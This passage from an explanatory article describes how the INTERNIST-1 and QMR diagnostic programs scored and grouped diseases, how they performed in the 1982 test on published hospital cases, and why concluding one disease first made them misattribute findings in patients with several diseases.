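# How INTERNIST-1 and QMR failed on patients with several diseases or unusual presentations

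## How did INTERNIST-1 and QMR reach a diagnosis?

INTERNIST-1 was a computer program for diagnosis in general internal medicine, which covers the non-surgical diseases of adults. A small group at the University of Pittsburgh began building it in the early 1970s. A physician entered findings from the patient's history, examination and laboratory tests. The program ranked the diseases that could explain them, prompted the physician for more information, and diagnosed one disease at a time until few important findings were left unexplained. Quick Medical Reference (QMR) followed in the 1980s. It ran on a microcomputer and used the same stored medical knowledge, but it let the physician lead the diagnosis.

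Earlier diagnostic programs covered narrow areas, such as abdominal pain or meningitis. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program meant for the whole field. A program for abdominal pain can perhaps assume that the patient has one condition from a short list, but in internal medicine some patients have several diseases at once, so the program must work out which findings belong to which disease. INTERNIST-1 did this with a few rules simple enough to work through by hand. Using them, it reached 25 of the 43 major diagnoses in its 1982 test on published hospital cases, but the same rules also account for a good part of its mistakes.

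### The builders and their first attempt

Jack Myers supplied the medical knowledge. He chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine from 1955 to 1970, and other clinicians consulted him on cases they could not solve. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers gave two reasons for turning to computers. Internal medicine had become too large for any one person to remember, and busy doctors often failed to consider an unusual disease even when they knew the facts that pointed to it. Harry Pople, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the diagnostic programs. Randolph Miller joined in 1973 as a second-year medical student who could already program, and later built QMR.

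Pople began by having Myers think aloud, which Myers said felt like a sort of psychoanalysis. Myers went through dozens of clinicopathological conferences, explaining at each step what a piece of information meant to him and why he was considering a given disease.

A clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a teaching exercise on a real and difficult case. Richard Cabot introduced the best-known series, from the Massachusetts General Hospital, in 1923, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes it. An expert physician receives the patient's history and early test results, then reasons in public to a list of possible diseases and a final diagnosis. The correct diagnosis, confirmed by pathology, is then revealed. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) likens the published cases to puzzles. Evaluators have used them as a standard for diagnostic programs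 since the 1950s, according to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). They suit this purpose because each has plenty of data and a known answer. However, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes them as highly curated, with a bias towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones.

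Pople's first program, which preceded INTERNIST-1, reasoned from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease, much as Myers had explained them to him. It was slow and kept falling into loops. Miller (2010) explains in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* that the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. Worse, when a patient's findings came from two independent diseases, or included one that no disease explained, the program kept searching for a single unifying explanation and never reached an answer.

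At Myers's suggestion, the group gave up on mechanisms and took a more empirical approach, using weighted lists of the findings that go with each disease and a rule for deciding what to look at first. In *DIALOG*, Pople, Myers and Miller (1975) presented the program under its original name, which they soon had to drop because of another company's product. They already claimed that the program was competent on difficult cases with multiple diagnoses.

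### The knowledge base

INTERNIST-1 drew all its conclusions from a knowledge base of disease profiles, each a list of the findings that physicians had reported in patients with that disease. A finding, also called a "manifestation" in the original papers, could be an item of history, a symptom, a physical sign or a test result. The list also included age, sex and predisposing factors such as heavy drinking. By 1982 the knowledge base held over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings, and Miller and colleagues estimated that it had taken 15 person-years of work.

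Each profile took two to four weeks of full-time reading. The contributor, often a senior medical student, read textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles. The contributor included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it in their own patients. A seminar under Myers then reviewed the draft. Miller gives an average of 85 findings per profile, ranging from 25 to 250. Myers refused to adjust the knowledge base merely to improve the program's performance on particular test cases. If the program missed a diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the profiles, but he filled it only when the literature supported the change.

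Each finding in a profile carried two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is an estimate of how often patients with the disease have the finding. The two can differ widely. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver from drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because it occurs in so many other illnesses.

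Each finding also had a third number, its import, which was the same in every disease. It ranged from 1 to 5 and measured how much the finding needed explaining in any patient. Myers gives loss of appetite an import of 1 and a massively enlarged spleen a 5.

The frequencies were based on counts in published case series. The evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians, because the literature seldom contained the figures needed to calculate them. Miller and colleagues call all three ratings shorthand for judgment and warn against treating them as measurements.

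The knowledge base also stored about 2,600 links between diseases. Each link recorded that one disease causes another, predisposes to it, precedes it or tends to occur alongside it. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, had links to cirrhosis and to hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure. Some of the links were to states of the body, such as chronic heart failure or uremia, which the builders had profiled as if they were diseases. This let the program put together a complicated illness from parts.

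Links also helped with a problem Myers noticed early. Diseases that affect many organs have very long profiles, which gave them an unfair advantage over diseases of a single organ. So the group split some of them up. Lupus of the kidney became one entry, to be compared with other kidney diseases, and lupus of the brain became another. Each had a special link back to the parent disease.

About 6,500 stored relations linked findings to one another. They covered common sense (a patient with scanty menstrual periods is female) and good practice, such as not proposing a needle biopsy of the liver when the platelet count is very low.

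### How the program scored a disease

INTERNIST-1 kept four lists for every disease under consideration: the patient's findings that the disease explained, the findings expected in the disease but absent in the patient, the patient's findings that the disease did not explain, and the findings in the disease's profile that had not yet been reported as present or absent. The program used the last list only to suggest questions, not to calculate the score. The other three added or subtracted points on the following scales.

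| Rating | Evoking strength | Points if present | Frequency | Points if absent | Import | Points if unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to point to any disease | +1 | | | | |
| 1 | The disease is a rare cause of the finding | +4 | Rare in the disease | −1 | Usually unimportant | −2 |
| 2 | It causes a substantial minority of instances | +10 | A substantial minority of cases | −4 | Can often be ignored | −6 |
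| 3 | It is the commonest cause, but not the overwhelming one | +20 | About half of cases | −7 | Medium importance | −10 |
| 4 | It is the overwhelming cause | +40 | The substantial majority | −15 | Can rarely be disregarded | −20 |
| 5 | The finding is pathognomonic: it settles the diagnosis | +80 | Essentially all cases | −30 | Must be explained | −40 |

A disease could also earn a bonus. If the program had already concluded one disease, every disease linked to it gained 20 points times the frequency number on the link. The complete formula is then:

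score = points for explained findings + link bonus − points for expected but absent findings − points for unexplained findings

An invented patient scored against the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis illustrates the arithmetic. A liver biopsy shows Mallory bodies, clumps of protein inside the liver cells, which have an evoking strength of 3 and add 20 points. The patient also has spider angiomata, small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin (strength 2, 10 points), jaundice (strength 1, 4 points) and fever (strength 0, 1 point). These findings total 35 points. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis, but the patient's appetite is good, which subtracts 15 points. The patient also has one finding of import 3 that the profile does not list, which subtracts another 10. The net score is 35 − 15 − 10 = 10.

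If this patient had lost his appetite, alcoholic hepatitis would have gained only 1 point, because the symptom is so nonspecific. Because he had not, it lost 15. The absence of a common symptom of this kind lowers a disease's score much more than its presence raises it, so the disease scores lower when a case is atypical.

The bonus can be large as well. The link from alcoholic hepatitis to hepatic encephalopathy has a frequency of 2, so once the program has concluded alcoholic hepatitis, encephalopathy starts with 40 points in hand. That equals the weight of a finding for which encephalopathy would be the overwhelming cause. (In his recollections Myers describes the bonuses as non-linear, but the 1982 rule is a plain multiple.)

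### Which diseases compete?

Scores alone are not enough to decide how a program should handle a patient who has two diseases. Suppose a liver disease scores 60 and a lung disease scores 55. If they are competing diagnoses, the program should look for evidence that separates them, but comparing their scores makes no sense if the patient may well have both. The builders first hoped to use a classification of diseases by organ and type to determine which diseases to compare, but it turned out to be too rigid. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, is both an infection of the liver cells and an infectious disease of the lymph nodes, and a strict hierarchy would have allowed it in only one of those categories.

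For this purpose, they replaced the hierarchy with what this account calls the partition rule. Two diseases compete if the patient's findings that one leaves unexplained are a subset of those the other leaves unexplained, because adding the second disease to the first would then explain nothing new. Otherwise the patient may have both.

In a made-up example, a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver and sharp chest pain. Suppose the profile of hepatitis contains the jaundice and the enlarged liver, the profile of gallstones contains only the jaundice, and the profile of pleurisy contains only the chest pain. Hepatitis leaves the chest pain unexplained, while gallstones leave both the chest pain and the enlarged liver unexplained. Hepatitis and gallstones compete because the second set includes everything in the first. Pleurisy leaves the jaundice and the enlarged liver unexplained. Neither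 that set nor the set for hepatitis contains the other, so the program would treat pleurisy as a possible second disease.

The top-ranked disease and its competitors form a problem area, a set of diagnoses of which the program assumes only one is present. Myers describes the effect as comparing apples with apples, heart diseases with heart diseases and not with brain diseases. The groupings usually came out that way, although the rule does not take organs into account. They depend entirely on which findings the patient has and which disease profiles list them, and Miller and colleagues concede that the resulting lists will not always resemble a clinician's.

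### The cycle

The user first entered the patient's positive and negative findings in the exact wording of the program's vocabulary. For each positive finding, the program looked up every disease whose profile contained it and added those diseases to one master list. It scored and sorted them, then set aside any that fell more than a fixed number of points below the leading disease. A disease that had been set aside could return if later answers raised its score. The program then applied the partition rule to the remaining diseases to find the problem area around the leading one.

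Next the program checked whether it could settle on a diagnosis, which its builders called "concluding". It concluded the leading disease immediately if that disease had no competitors. Otherwise, the disease had to be at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The size of the score itself made no difference, so the program would have concluded the invented patient's alcoholic hepatitis, with its 10 points, if it had led the list and had no competitors in its problem area.

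The builders chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a pathognomonic finding, so that one such finding would not be enough to settle the diagnosis. Under their own scoring, however, one was often enough. A competing disease whose profile lacks the finding doesn't get the 80 points, and it also loses points for leaving the finding unexplained. If the finding's import is 3 or higher, that penalty is at least 10, so two diseases that were otherwise tied end up at least 90 points apart.

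If the leading disease was not far enough ahead, the program asked questions, which it chose according to how close the other diseases' scores were. When the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, the program entered pursuing mode and asked about findings with a high evoking strength for the leader, to increase its lead. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top score, it tried to rule some out by asking about findings so frequent in those diseases that a "no" would count heavily against them. With two to four diseases in that range, it entered discriminating mode and asked questions likely to separate their scores. In every mode, it asked all the helpful questions about history and physical examination before moving on to laboratory tests, and left expensive or invasive tests until last. It asked questions in small groups, and scored and partitioned the diseases again after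 each group. If the leader changed, the program switched to a different problem area, rather like a doctor dropping an unpromising line of inquiry.

Once the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it marked every finding on that disease's profile as explained and stopped considering it. It then added the link bonuses and repeated the process with the remaining findings. This is how it diagnosed several diseases in one patient. It could not retract a conclusion, even if later findings contradicted it.

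Sometimes the program ran out of useful questions while several candidate diseases remained and the leading one had not met the criterion. It then "deferred" by printing the candidates in order of score, with a notice that it could not decide between them. The whole consultation ended when no unexplained finding had an import above 2.

The developers deliberately designed the program to deal with one problem at a time, and at first they seem to have been pleased with this choice. *The Formation of Composite Hypotheses in Diagnostic Problem Solving*, an early paper on INTERNIST, reports correct diagnoses in the great majority of the clinical cases tested. It also suggests that the search would improve considerably if the program could consider the component problems and the relations between them at the same time.

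### A real case: Case 30-1969

Miller and colleagues published the transcript of one complete run, on a case from a 1969 clinicopathological conference (CPC). The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver, a swollen abdomen and sharp pain in the side of her chest. The user entered 50 positive findings and 15 negative ones, including no fever and no history of alcoholism.

Chronic active hepatitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the liver, ranked first. The program printed the findings in two groups. The "considering" group contained those that this disease explained, such as the jaundice, the spider angiomata and several abnormal liver tests. The "disregarding" group contained those it did not explain: the chest pain, the lopsided swelling of the thyroid, signs of fluid in the abdomen, a high level of ammonia in the blood, and asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands.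 The only close competitor was primary biliary cirrhosis, which attacks the small bile ducts. Because there were only two contenders, the program chose the discriminating mode.

The program asked about cholesterol, since a high value would have favored biliary cirrhosis, but the published case gave no figure. It asked about fatty deposits in the skin and a particular deformity of the red blood cells, and the user answered no to both. Then it asked about blood urea, a measure of kidney function, because it was about to ask for a urine test that can mislead when the kidneys are failing, and a stored relation between findings made it check the kidneys first. After these answers it diagnosed chronic active hepatitis. Its builders remark that it had probably been close to doing so before it asked anything.

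On the second round the program turned to the findings that hepatitis did not explain. It concluded transudative ascites, an accumulation of watery fluid in the abdomen, from the recent weight gain, the swollen abdomen and the abdominal fluid results. Ascites had received a bonus for its link to chronic active hepatitis, which can cause it. On the third round the program considered the asterixis, the ammonia, the rapid pulse and the wide gap between the upper and lower blood pressure, and it pursued hepatic encephalopathy, which also had a link bonus. It asked whether anyone had obtained spinal fluid. Nobody had, and no helpful questions remained, so the program used its looser criterion for that situation and concluded hepatic encephalopathy.

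The users stopped the program at that point because it had covered the relevant major diagnoses. Otherwise, it would have gone on to consider the arthritis and the pleurisy.

A physician would probably describe this patient as having one illness, a failing liver, with two of its complications. INTERNIST-1 reached the same diagnosis through three separate decisions, connected by the links. The links could affect only the second and third decisions, because the program gave no bonus until it had concluded a diagnosis. In this case the first conclusion was right, so the bonus helped the program reach the next two.

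### QMR: the same knowledge, used differently

A full consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a shared computer at Stanford, which was one reason for building QMR, a more convenient system. Miller started from small programs he had written to display the knowledge base on a personal computer, and Fred Masarie, a physician, soon shared the programming. QMR also required less typing. To enter pain in the right upper part of the abdomen, INTERNIST-1 users had to type the full official phrase, but QMR users could type "PAI ABD RUQ".

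By 1989, QMR's knowledge base had grown to about 600 disorders and more than 4,250 findings. *Use of the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Program as a Tool for Medical Education* (Miller and Masarie, 1989) describes three levels of use. At the simplest level, QMR was an electronic textbook that a physician could use to look up the most common findings in a rare disease or list every disease in which a given finding occurs.

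At the intermediate level, QMR combined pieces of the knowledge base. A user could enter a few findings of concern and ask which disease, or which set of related diseases, fitted them best. In Miller's example, the findings were fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, came first, but the list also included combinations, such as rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications. INTERNIST-1 could reach a combination only by diagnosing each disease in turn. At this level a user could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the unreported findings worth looking for next. INTERNIST-1 had used similar lists internally for scoring, but QMR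 displayed them for the physician to judge.

At the third level QMR worked as a consultant on a whole case, with diagnostic algorithms like those of INTERNIST-1.

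## What did the 1982 test on published hospital cases find?

By 1981 the Pittsburgh group had run hundreds of cases through INTERNIST-1, but they had used those cases to find and correct its weaknesses, so its success on them was a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. The first systematic test appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1982, in the same paper that set out the program's rules. Miller and colleagues ran INTERNIST-1 on 19 published cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital. They compared its diagnoses with those of the clinicians who had cared for the patients and the experts who had discussed the cases at the hospital's CPCs. Of the 43 major diagnoses, the program found 25, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 35.

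### How the test worked

Many of the cases used in development had been CPCs from the journal, so the testers took new ones from 1969, a year whose cases they had never given the program. They went through the first 42 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses all had a profile in the knowledge base. These 19 cases averaged a little over two major diagnoses each, so they suited a program built for patients with several diseases.

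The testers did not alter the knowledge base during the evaluation. They entered only findings available to the discussant, which were those that appeared in the published case before the pathologist's answer. INTERNIST-1 could ask questions, but the user had to answer them from the printed case. Its questions could therefore bring out details the user had left out, but not the results of tests the hospital had never done.

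A diagnosis counted as correct if pathologists had confirmed it or if everyone agreed that the patient had the clinical syndrome. Miller and colleagues separated major diagnoses, those central to the patient's problem, from minor ones. The minor ones included diseases that the published account described only in part and conditions that had cleared up with treatment. The published results cover only the major diagnoses.

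A correct diagnosis could be definitive or tentative. A definitive diagnosis stated that the patient had the disease, which for INTERNIST-1 meant concluding it. A tentative diagnosis was the top entry in an unresolved list, which for INTERNIST-1 meant deferring. If the right disease came second on such a list, it received no credit. That is a strict rule for a program meant to remind doctors of diseases they might overlook, because a doctor reading the list would have seen the right disease.

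The testers counted wrong diagnoses separately from missed ones, so one mistake could count twice. In Case 23-1969, the patient had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, but INTERNIST-1 diagnosed a hepatoma, a cancer of the liver. Under the scoring rules, this was both a missed diagnosis and a wrong definitive one.

### The results

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
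|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total found, of 43** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total wrong** | **11** | **13** | **13** |

An early paper on INTERNIST reported correct diagnoses in the great majority of its test cases. In the 1982 test, on cases the builders had not used before, the program found fewer than six in ten of the major diagnoses. The two results are not strictly comparable because the cases differed, but the 1982 figure is the better guide to how the program would do on a new case of this kind.

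The physicians found more diseases partly because they made more diagnoses. Counting both correct and wrong diagnoses, INTERNIST-1 made 36, the clinicians 41 and the discussants 48. Similar shares of these were correct (69% for the program, 68% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants), so INTERNIST-1 fell behind mainly by leaving diseases out. Even if each of its 11 wrong diagnoses had taken the place of a disease it missed, it would still have missed another seven without naming anything in their place.

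The discussants, by contrast, made more wrong diagnoses (13) than they missed correct ones (eight), so at least five of their wrong diagnoses were extra diseases rather than substitutes for a missed one. They also stated 40 of their 48 diagnoses as definitive, compared with 22 of 36 for INTERNIST-1. The format may have contributed to this, since discussants speak to an audience that is waiting for an answer. INTERNIST-1 made the fewest wrong definitive diagnoses, but also the fewest definitive diagnoses overall.

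In 11 of INTERNIST-1's 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both had also failed to make the diagnosis, while in the other seven both had made it. This comparison makes the program look slightly better than it was, because a failure by either party is enough to count. The discussants missed only eight diagnoses in the whole series, so they must have found at least ten of the 18 that the program missed.

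The clinicians, the discussant or both missed 18 of the 43 diagnoses, and INTERNIST-1 found seven of those (39%). It found 18 of the 25 diagnoses (72%) that the clinicians and the discussant both made. The program therefore did worse where the physicians did worse, but it still missed more than a quarter of the diagnoses that both had made. The discussant also made a wrong diagnosis in four of the five situations where INTERNIST-1 made a wrong definitive diagnosis, though not necessarily the same one.

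### What kinds of error did the program make?

Miller and colleagues traced the program's missed and wrong diagnoses to eight types of error, four in the knowledge base and four in the program itself.

Two of the knowledge-base errors, incomplete and incorrect material, are found in any large reference work. Material was incomplete when a disease profile lacked a finding that belonged in it, or when the vocabulary had no term for something important in the case. Incorrect material included findings with the wrong evoking strength, frequency or import.

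The other two knowledge-base errors arose because the profiles could not express anatomy or severity well. In Case 23-1969, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. An enlarged liver and a swollen pancreas can both do this, and INTERNIST-1 could not tell their effects apart, so it diagnosed liver cancer. Severity accounted for two failures. In one, the program did not adequately recognize how severe a patient's low blood potassium was. In the other, it did not recognize how badly widespread vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, had affected an organ system.

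The program's most common fault was attributing findings to the wrong cause. This happened six times, and Miller and colleagues call it the program's greatest failing in the evaluation. It happened because once the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it treated that disease as the explanation for every finding on the disease's profile. The other faults in the program were that it did not reason about time, its scoring method sometimes failed, and it could not take an overview of a complicated case.

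The two groups of faults overlap. The tally lists the lack of reasoning about time as a program fault, but elsewhere in the same paper the builders blame the form of the disease profiles. They also count wrong attribution as a program fault, but propose to fix it with a new kind of profile that separates the factors that lead to a disease from the findings it produces. Such faults are harder to repair than a missing finding, because a contributor can add a finding to one profile without changing anything else. Giving location, severity and cause a proper place would require a new profile design and the revision of more than 500 profiles.

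The builders classified the errors themselves, knowing the right answers, so the counts also depend on their judgment. A wrong diagnosis could have more than one cause. When INTERNIST-1 missed a second disease, for instance, they had to decide whether the cause was a poor score, the lack of an overview of the case, or a finding already attributed to an earlier diagnosis. Another reader of the same transcripts might have classified the errors differently.

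### How much weight can the results bear?

Nineteen cases is a small sample. If the 43 diagnoses were independent of one another, a standard 95% confidence interval for the program's 58% would run from about 43% to 72%. The clinicians' 65% is well inside that range, so the test cannot establish whether they were better than the program. The discussants' 81% is outside it, so chance is a less likely explanation for that gap. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because the diagnoses were not independent. INTERNIST-1 could not take a conclusion back, so an early mistake could spoil later diagnoses in the same patient.

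The results count diagnoses rather than patients, which is a more serious limitation for judging how the program handled several diseases at once. The 18 misses might have fallen in 18 different patients, leaving only one of the 19 with a complete set of diagnoses, or they might have clustered in a few very complicated cases. The results also don't separate patients with one major diagnosis from patients with three. The test therefore can't show that INTERNIST-1 did worse when a patient had more diseases. The evidence for that has to come from the types of error and from the individual cases.

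Members of the project that built INTERNIST-1 ran the test, and they read the final diagnoses before entering any case because they had to check that the knowledge base contained them. Someone then had to translate the published prose into the program's fixed vocabulary. Case 30-1969, the case with a published transcript, took 65 entries before the program's first question. The user had to choose an official phrase for each entry and decide which normal results to enter. A person who knows that the patient has pancreatitis may make these choices a little differently from one who doesn't, even without meaning to help the program. Miller and colleagues describe no step to prevent this.

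The users ended the run in that transcript with the arthritis and the pleurisy still unexplained. If they had continued, INTERNIST-1 might have explained them correctly, or it might have added a wrong diagnosis or two. A doctor with a real patient would not have known when to stop. If the testers ended other runs in the same way, the count of 11 wrong diagnoses is lower than an ordinary user would have seen. The paper gives no stopping rule for the 19 cases, so readers cannot tell how much difference this made.

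*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, a later evaluation, avoided some of these difficulties. It tested QMR and three other programs on 105 difficult cases involving real patients, summarized by ten expert clinicians.

The program found 58% of the diagnoses in the CPCs, but this figure is not an estimate of its accuracy in practice, which could be higher or lower. The journal publishes cases that are hard enough to teach something, so the program might do better on the patients of an ordinary ward. But in a published case, someone has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and organized the results. Much of the difficulty on a ward lies in deciding what to look for, and the test largely left out that step. Miller and colleagues held that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for clinical use.

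The comparison with physicians is also uneven, because the clinicians, the discussants and INTERNIST-1 worked under different conditions. The clinicians made their diagnoses while treating the patient. They could examine the patient again and may have known things the published case left out, but they also had to act before they had all the information. The discussants worked from the written case, had no one to treat, and knew that the hospital had chosen the case for discussion. INTERNIST-1 received the same written case, minus anything its vocabulary could not express.

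The program had advantages of its own. The testers had selected cases whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base, while the physicians might not have learned about them all. The program's builders had also compiled that knowledge base during the 1970s and early 1980s, and the published transcript dates from May 1981, while the physicians were working with the medicine of 1969. Nobody has measured how much the extra years of literature helped, but for any disease that doctors came to understand better in the 1970s, the program could draw on knowledge the physicians didn't have.

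### The verdict in 1982 and after

In the paper's abstract, Miller and colleagues, who built INTERNIST-1, describe its performance as "qualitatively similar" to that of the hospital clinicians but inferior to that of the discussants, and conclude that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They list the program's inability to explain its reasoning among the faults to overcome, a fault that a count of right and wrong diagnoses could not reveal. Without an explanation, a doctor has little basis for deciding whether to believe the program's conclusion.

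They also thought INTERNIST-1 had done remarkably well for a program with such simple rules. For the time being they regarded it as a research tool, and they wanted a prospective trial before anyone used it on patients. The trial would follow new patients as they came in and compare the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient.

G. Octo Barnett, a physician, wrote the editorial that accompanied the paper. As early as the 1950s, he had proposed using time-sharing computers, which let many people work on one machine, to improve medical care (Ash and Sittig, 2015, *From “farm boy” to director of the laboratory of computer science*). He directed a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, the source of all 19 cases.

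Neither INTERNIST-1 nor its rivals came into clinical use quickly. In 1987 the same journal published *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a commentary on why the promised revolution in computer diagnosis had not arrived. It reported that few programs, if any, were actively serving as consultants to physicians.

Wolfram (1994), in *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I*, reviewed the evaluations of the program and the systems derived from it. He considered the knowledge base the project's major result, and he expected its most successful descendant in the near future to be QMR, used as an electronic textbook. A physician who uses QMR this way looks up what Myers and his students compiled about a disease and makes the diagnosis without the scoring and partition rules that the 1982 test evaluated.

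## Why did patients with several diseases mislead the program?

INTERNIST-1 diagnosed a patient's diseases one at a time. This let it identify several diseases in one patient, but it also led to the program's most common mistake. The program could attribute findings to a disease it had diagnosed early when another disease had caused them, which left fewer findings to prompt a search for the other disease.

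### What the method did well

Because INTERNIST-1 worked on one problem at a time, it could leave much of a complicated case for later. In its first round on the woman with the failing liver (Case 30-1969), it listed 24 findings that chronic active hepatitis explained and 15 to disregard for the moment, including her chest pain and swollen thyroid. Pople's first program would have kept searching for a single explanation of everything. INTERNIST-1 could set the chest pain aside without deciding whether it came from a second disease or meant nothing. Even patients with one disease have findings that don't fit. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, gives some of the reasons: patients misreport their history, old illnesses leave traces, and laboratory tests give false positives.

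Pople thought that doctors work in a similar way. He cites studies in which experienced physicians formed working hypotheses very early, from only a few facts, and used them to decide what to ask next. But people tend to cling to their first view of a problem, sometimes against overwhelming evidence. INTERNIST-1 could switch to a different problem as answers came in, and Pople reports that it almost always reached an appropriate view of the case eventually. However, it could no longer switch once it had concluded a diagnosis.

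The program's way of choosing between competing diagnoses also did well in a small experiment that Pople describes. For a 1981 MIT thesis, Sherman tested two methods on 35 cases of birth defects, using the same medical knowledge for both. One method accepted a diagnosis when its score passed a fixed threshold. The other, modeled on INTERNIST-1, accepted the leading diagnosis when its score was far enough ahead of the runner-up's. The INTERNIST-1 method reached the correct syndrome in 34 cases and no conclusion in the other, while the fixed threshold gave the correct syndrome in 30. The difference was not statistically significant. Each case also appears to have had only one correct syndrome, so the experiment did not test how well the methods separated two diseases in one patient.

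### How one disease got the credit for another's findings

Once INTERNIST-1 concluded that a patient had a disease, it marked the findings on that disease's profile as explained and stopped using them to suggest new diseases or calculate scores. If the user later entered another finding from the same profile, the program marked that as explained too.

The program needed some rule of this kind. In Case 30-1969, primary biliary cirrhosis was the close competitor of chronic active hepatitis, and the two diseases shared many findings. If the jaundice and abnormal liver tests had kept their full weight after the program concluded hepatitis, biliary cirrhosis would have stayed near the top of the list, and the program might well have diagnosed it next from the same evidence.

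A profile records what tends to accompany a disease, but the program used it as a record of what the disease causes. The 24 findings that the program listed under chronic active hepatitis included the patient's sex and her age, which was over 55. Hepatitis caused neither, but listing them did no harm because age and sex seldom need a diagnosis to explain them.

Another finding on the same list, a positive test for rheumatoid factor, could have mattered more. This antibody is common in rheumatoid arthritis but also occurs in chronic liver disease. The patient also had a history of arthritis, thickening around her joints and a reduced range of movement. Once the program had concluded that she had hepatitis, it could no longer count the antibody as evidence for rheumatoid arthritis. The liver disease may have caused the antibody, but the program had no way to weigh that possibility against rheumatoid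 arthritis. The users stopped the run before it reached the arthritis, so the effect on a later diagnosis is unknown.

This fault affected case 17-1969, one of the 19 cases in the 1982 test. The patient had low blood potassium, which INTERNIST-1 counted as explained by hepatic encephalopathy because it was on that disease's profile. The program therefore did not search for another cause. Miller and colleagues point out that this reverses the proper relation, because low potassium makes a patient with liver disease more likely to develop encephalopathy. The low potassium needed a separate explanation, commonly vomiting, diarrhea or diuretic drugs, and a doctor would want to know which was responsible in order to treat it.

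Low potassium belonged on that profile because it gives a doctor more reason to suspect encephalopathy in a patient with a bad liver, which is what an evoking strength is meant to capture. But a finding that suggests a disease may also be one of its causes, and the profiles listed predisposing factors and effects together without distinguishing them.

The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis has the same defect. It lists chronic alcoholism and recent drinking, each with an evoking strength of 2, among the symptoms and laboratory results. When the program concludes alcoholic hepatitis, it marks the drinking as explained, as if the disease had caused it. Other diseases that drinking promotes then lose the points they would have received for it. Links between diseases can make up for this. For example, a link from alcoholic hepatitis gives acute pancreatitis 40 points. But the profile has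 only six links, and none leads to the heart muscle damage that alcohol can cause, so that disease would lose its points for drinking without receiving any through a link.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how much difference one misattributed finding can make. A patient has two diseases, A and B. A accounts for most of the findings, and the program correctly concludes it first. Three other findings come from B:

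- X is a strong sign of B, with an evoking strength of 4 and an import of 4. A can also cause X, though it rarely does, so X is on A's profile as well.
- Y and Z are weaker signs of B, each with an evoking strength of 1. They are not on A's profile.

Disease C, which the patient does not have, is a more likely cause of Y and Z than B is, so Y and Z each have an evoking strength of 2 for C. C does not cause X. No findings expected in B or C are known to be absent. B should start the second round far ahead of C, but the program has already attributed X to A.

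| | If X still counted | After the program credits X to A |
|---|---|---|
| B: points for X | +40 | 0 |
| B: points for Y and Z | +8 | +8 |
| **B: total** | **48** | **8** |
| C: points for Y and Z | +20 | +20 |
| C: penalty for leaving X unexplained | −20 | 0 |
| **C: total** | **0** | **20** |

B drops from 48 points to 8 because it no longer gets credit for X. C rises from 0 to 20 because the program no longer penalizes it for failing to explain X. C, the wrong disease, now leads B, the right one, by 12 points.

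The program now tries to discriminate between C and B. If B had led by 48 points, the program would have entered pursuing mode and asked about findings specific to B. If it had then run out of useful questions, it would have concluded B even without the usual 90-point lead. When it is discriminating between the two, a clear answer might still lead the program to B, but if no useful questions remain, it defers, with C at the top of the list. Under the 1982 scoring rules, this outcome would count as two errors, a missed diagnosis of B and a wrong tentative diagnosis of C.

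The outcome depends on which disease the program concludes first. It always starts with the highest-scoring disease, which was A because A had more findings. If it had started with B, it would have credited X to B and would probably have diagnosed A next from A's many other findings.

The number of findings can be a poor guide to which problem should come first. Pople observes that many minor findings sometimes outweighed a few specific and important ones, which the program then disregarded. One reason is that it counted closely related findings as if they were independent. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice adds 4 points, dark urine another 4 and bilirubin in the urine 10, yet excess bilirubin, a yellow pigment from broken-down red blood cells, can produce all three. Miller and colleagues found that this double counting gave too much of an advantage to the most common explanation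 for a set of findings. The program was therefore likely to begin with a disease that produces many overlapping signs, and it could attribute findings to that disease instead of to a second one with fewer but more telling signs.

If B had caused only X, the partition rule would have treated A and B as competitors, because B explains nothing that A does not. After concluding A, the program would have marked X as explained and would not have considered B, since no remaining finding suggested it. This is sensible when the patient has only A, but when the patient has both diseases, the program misses B and has no unexplained finding to reveal the mistake.

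### An effect that depends on something else

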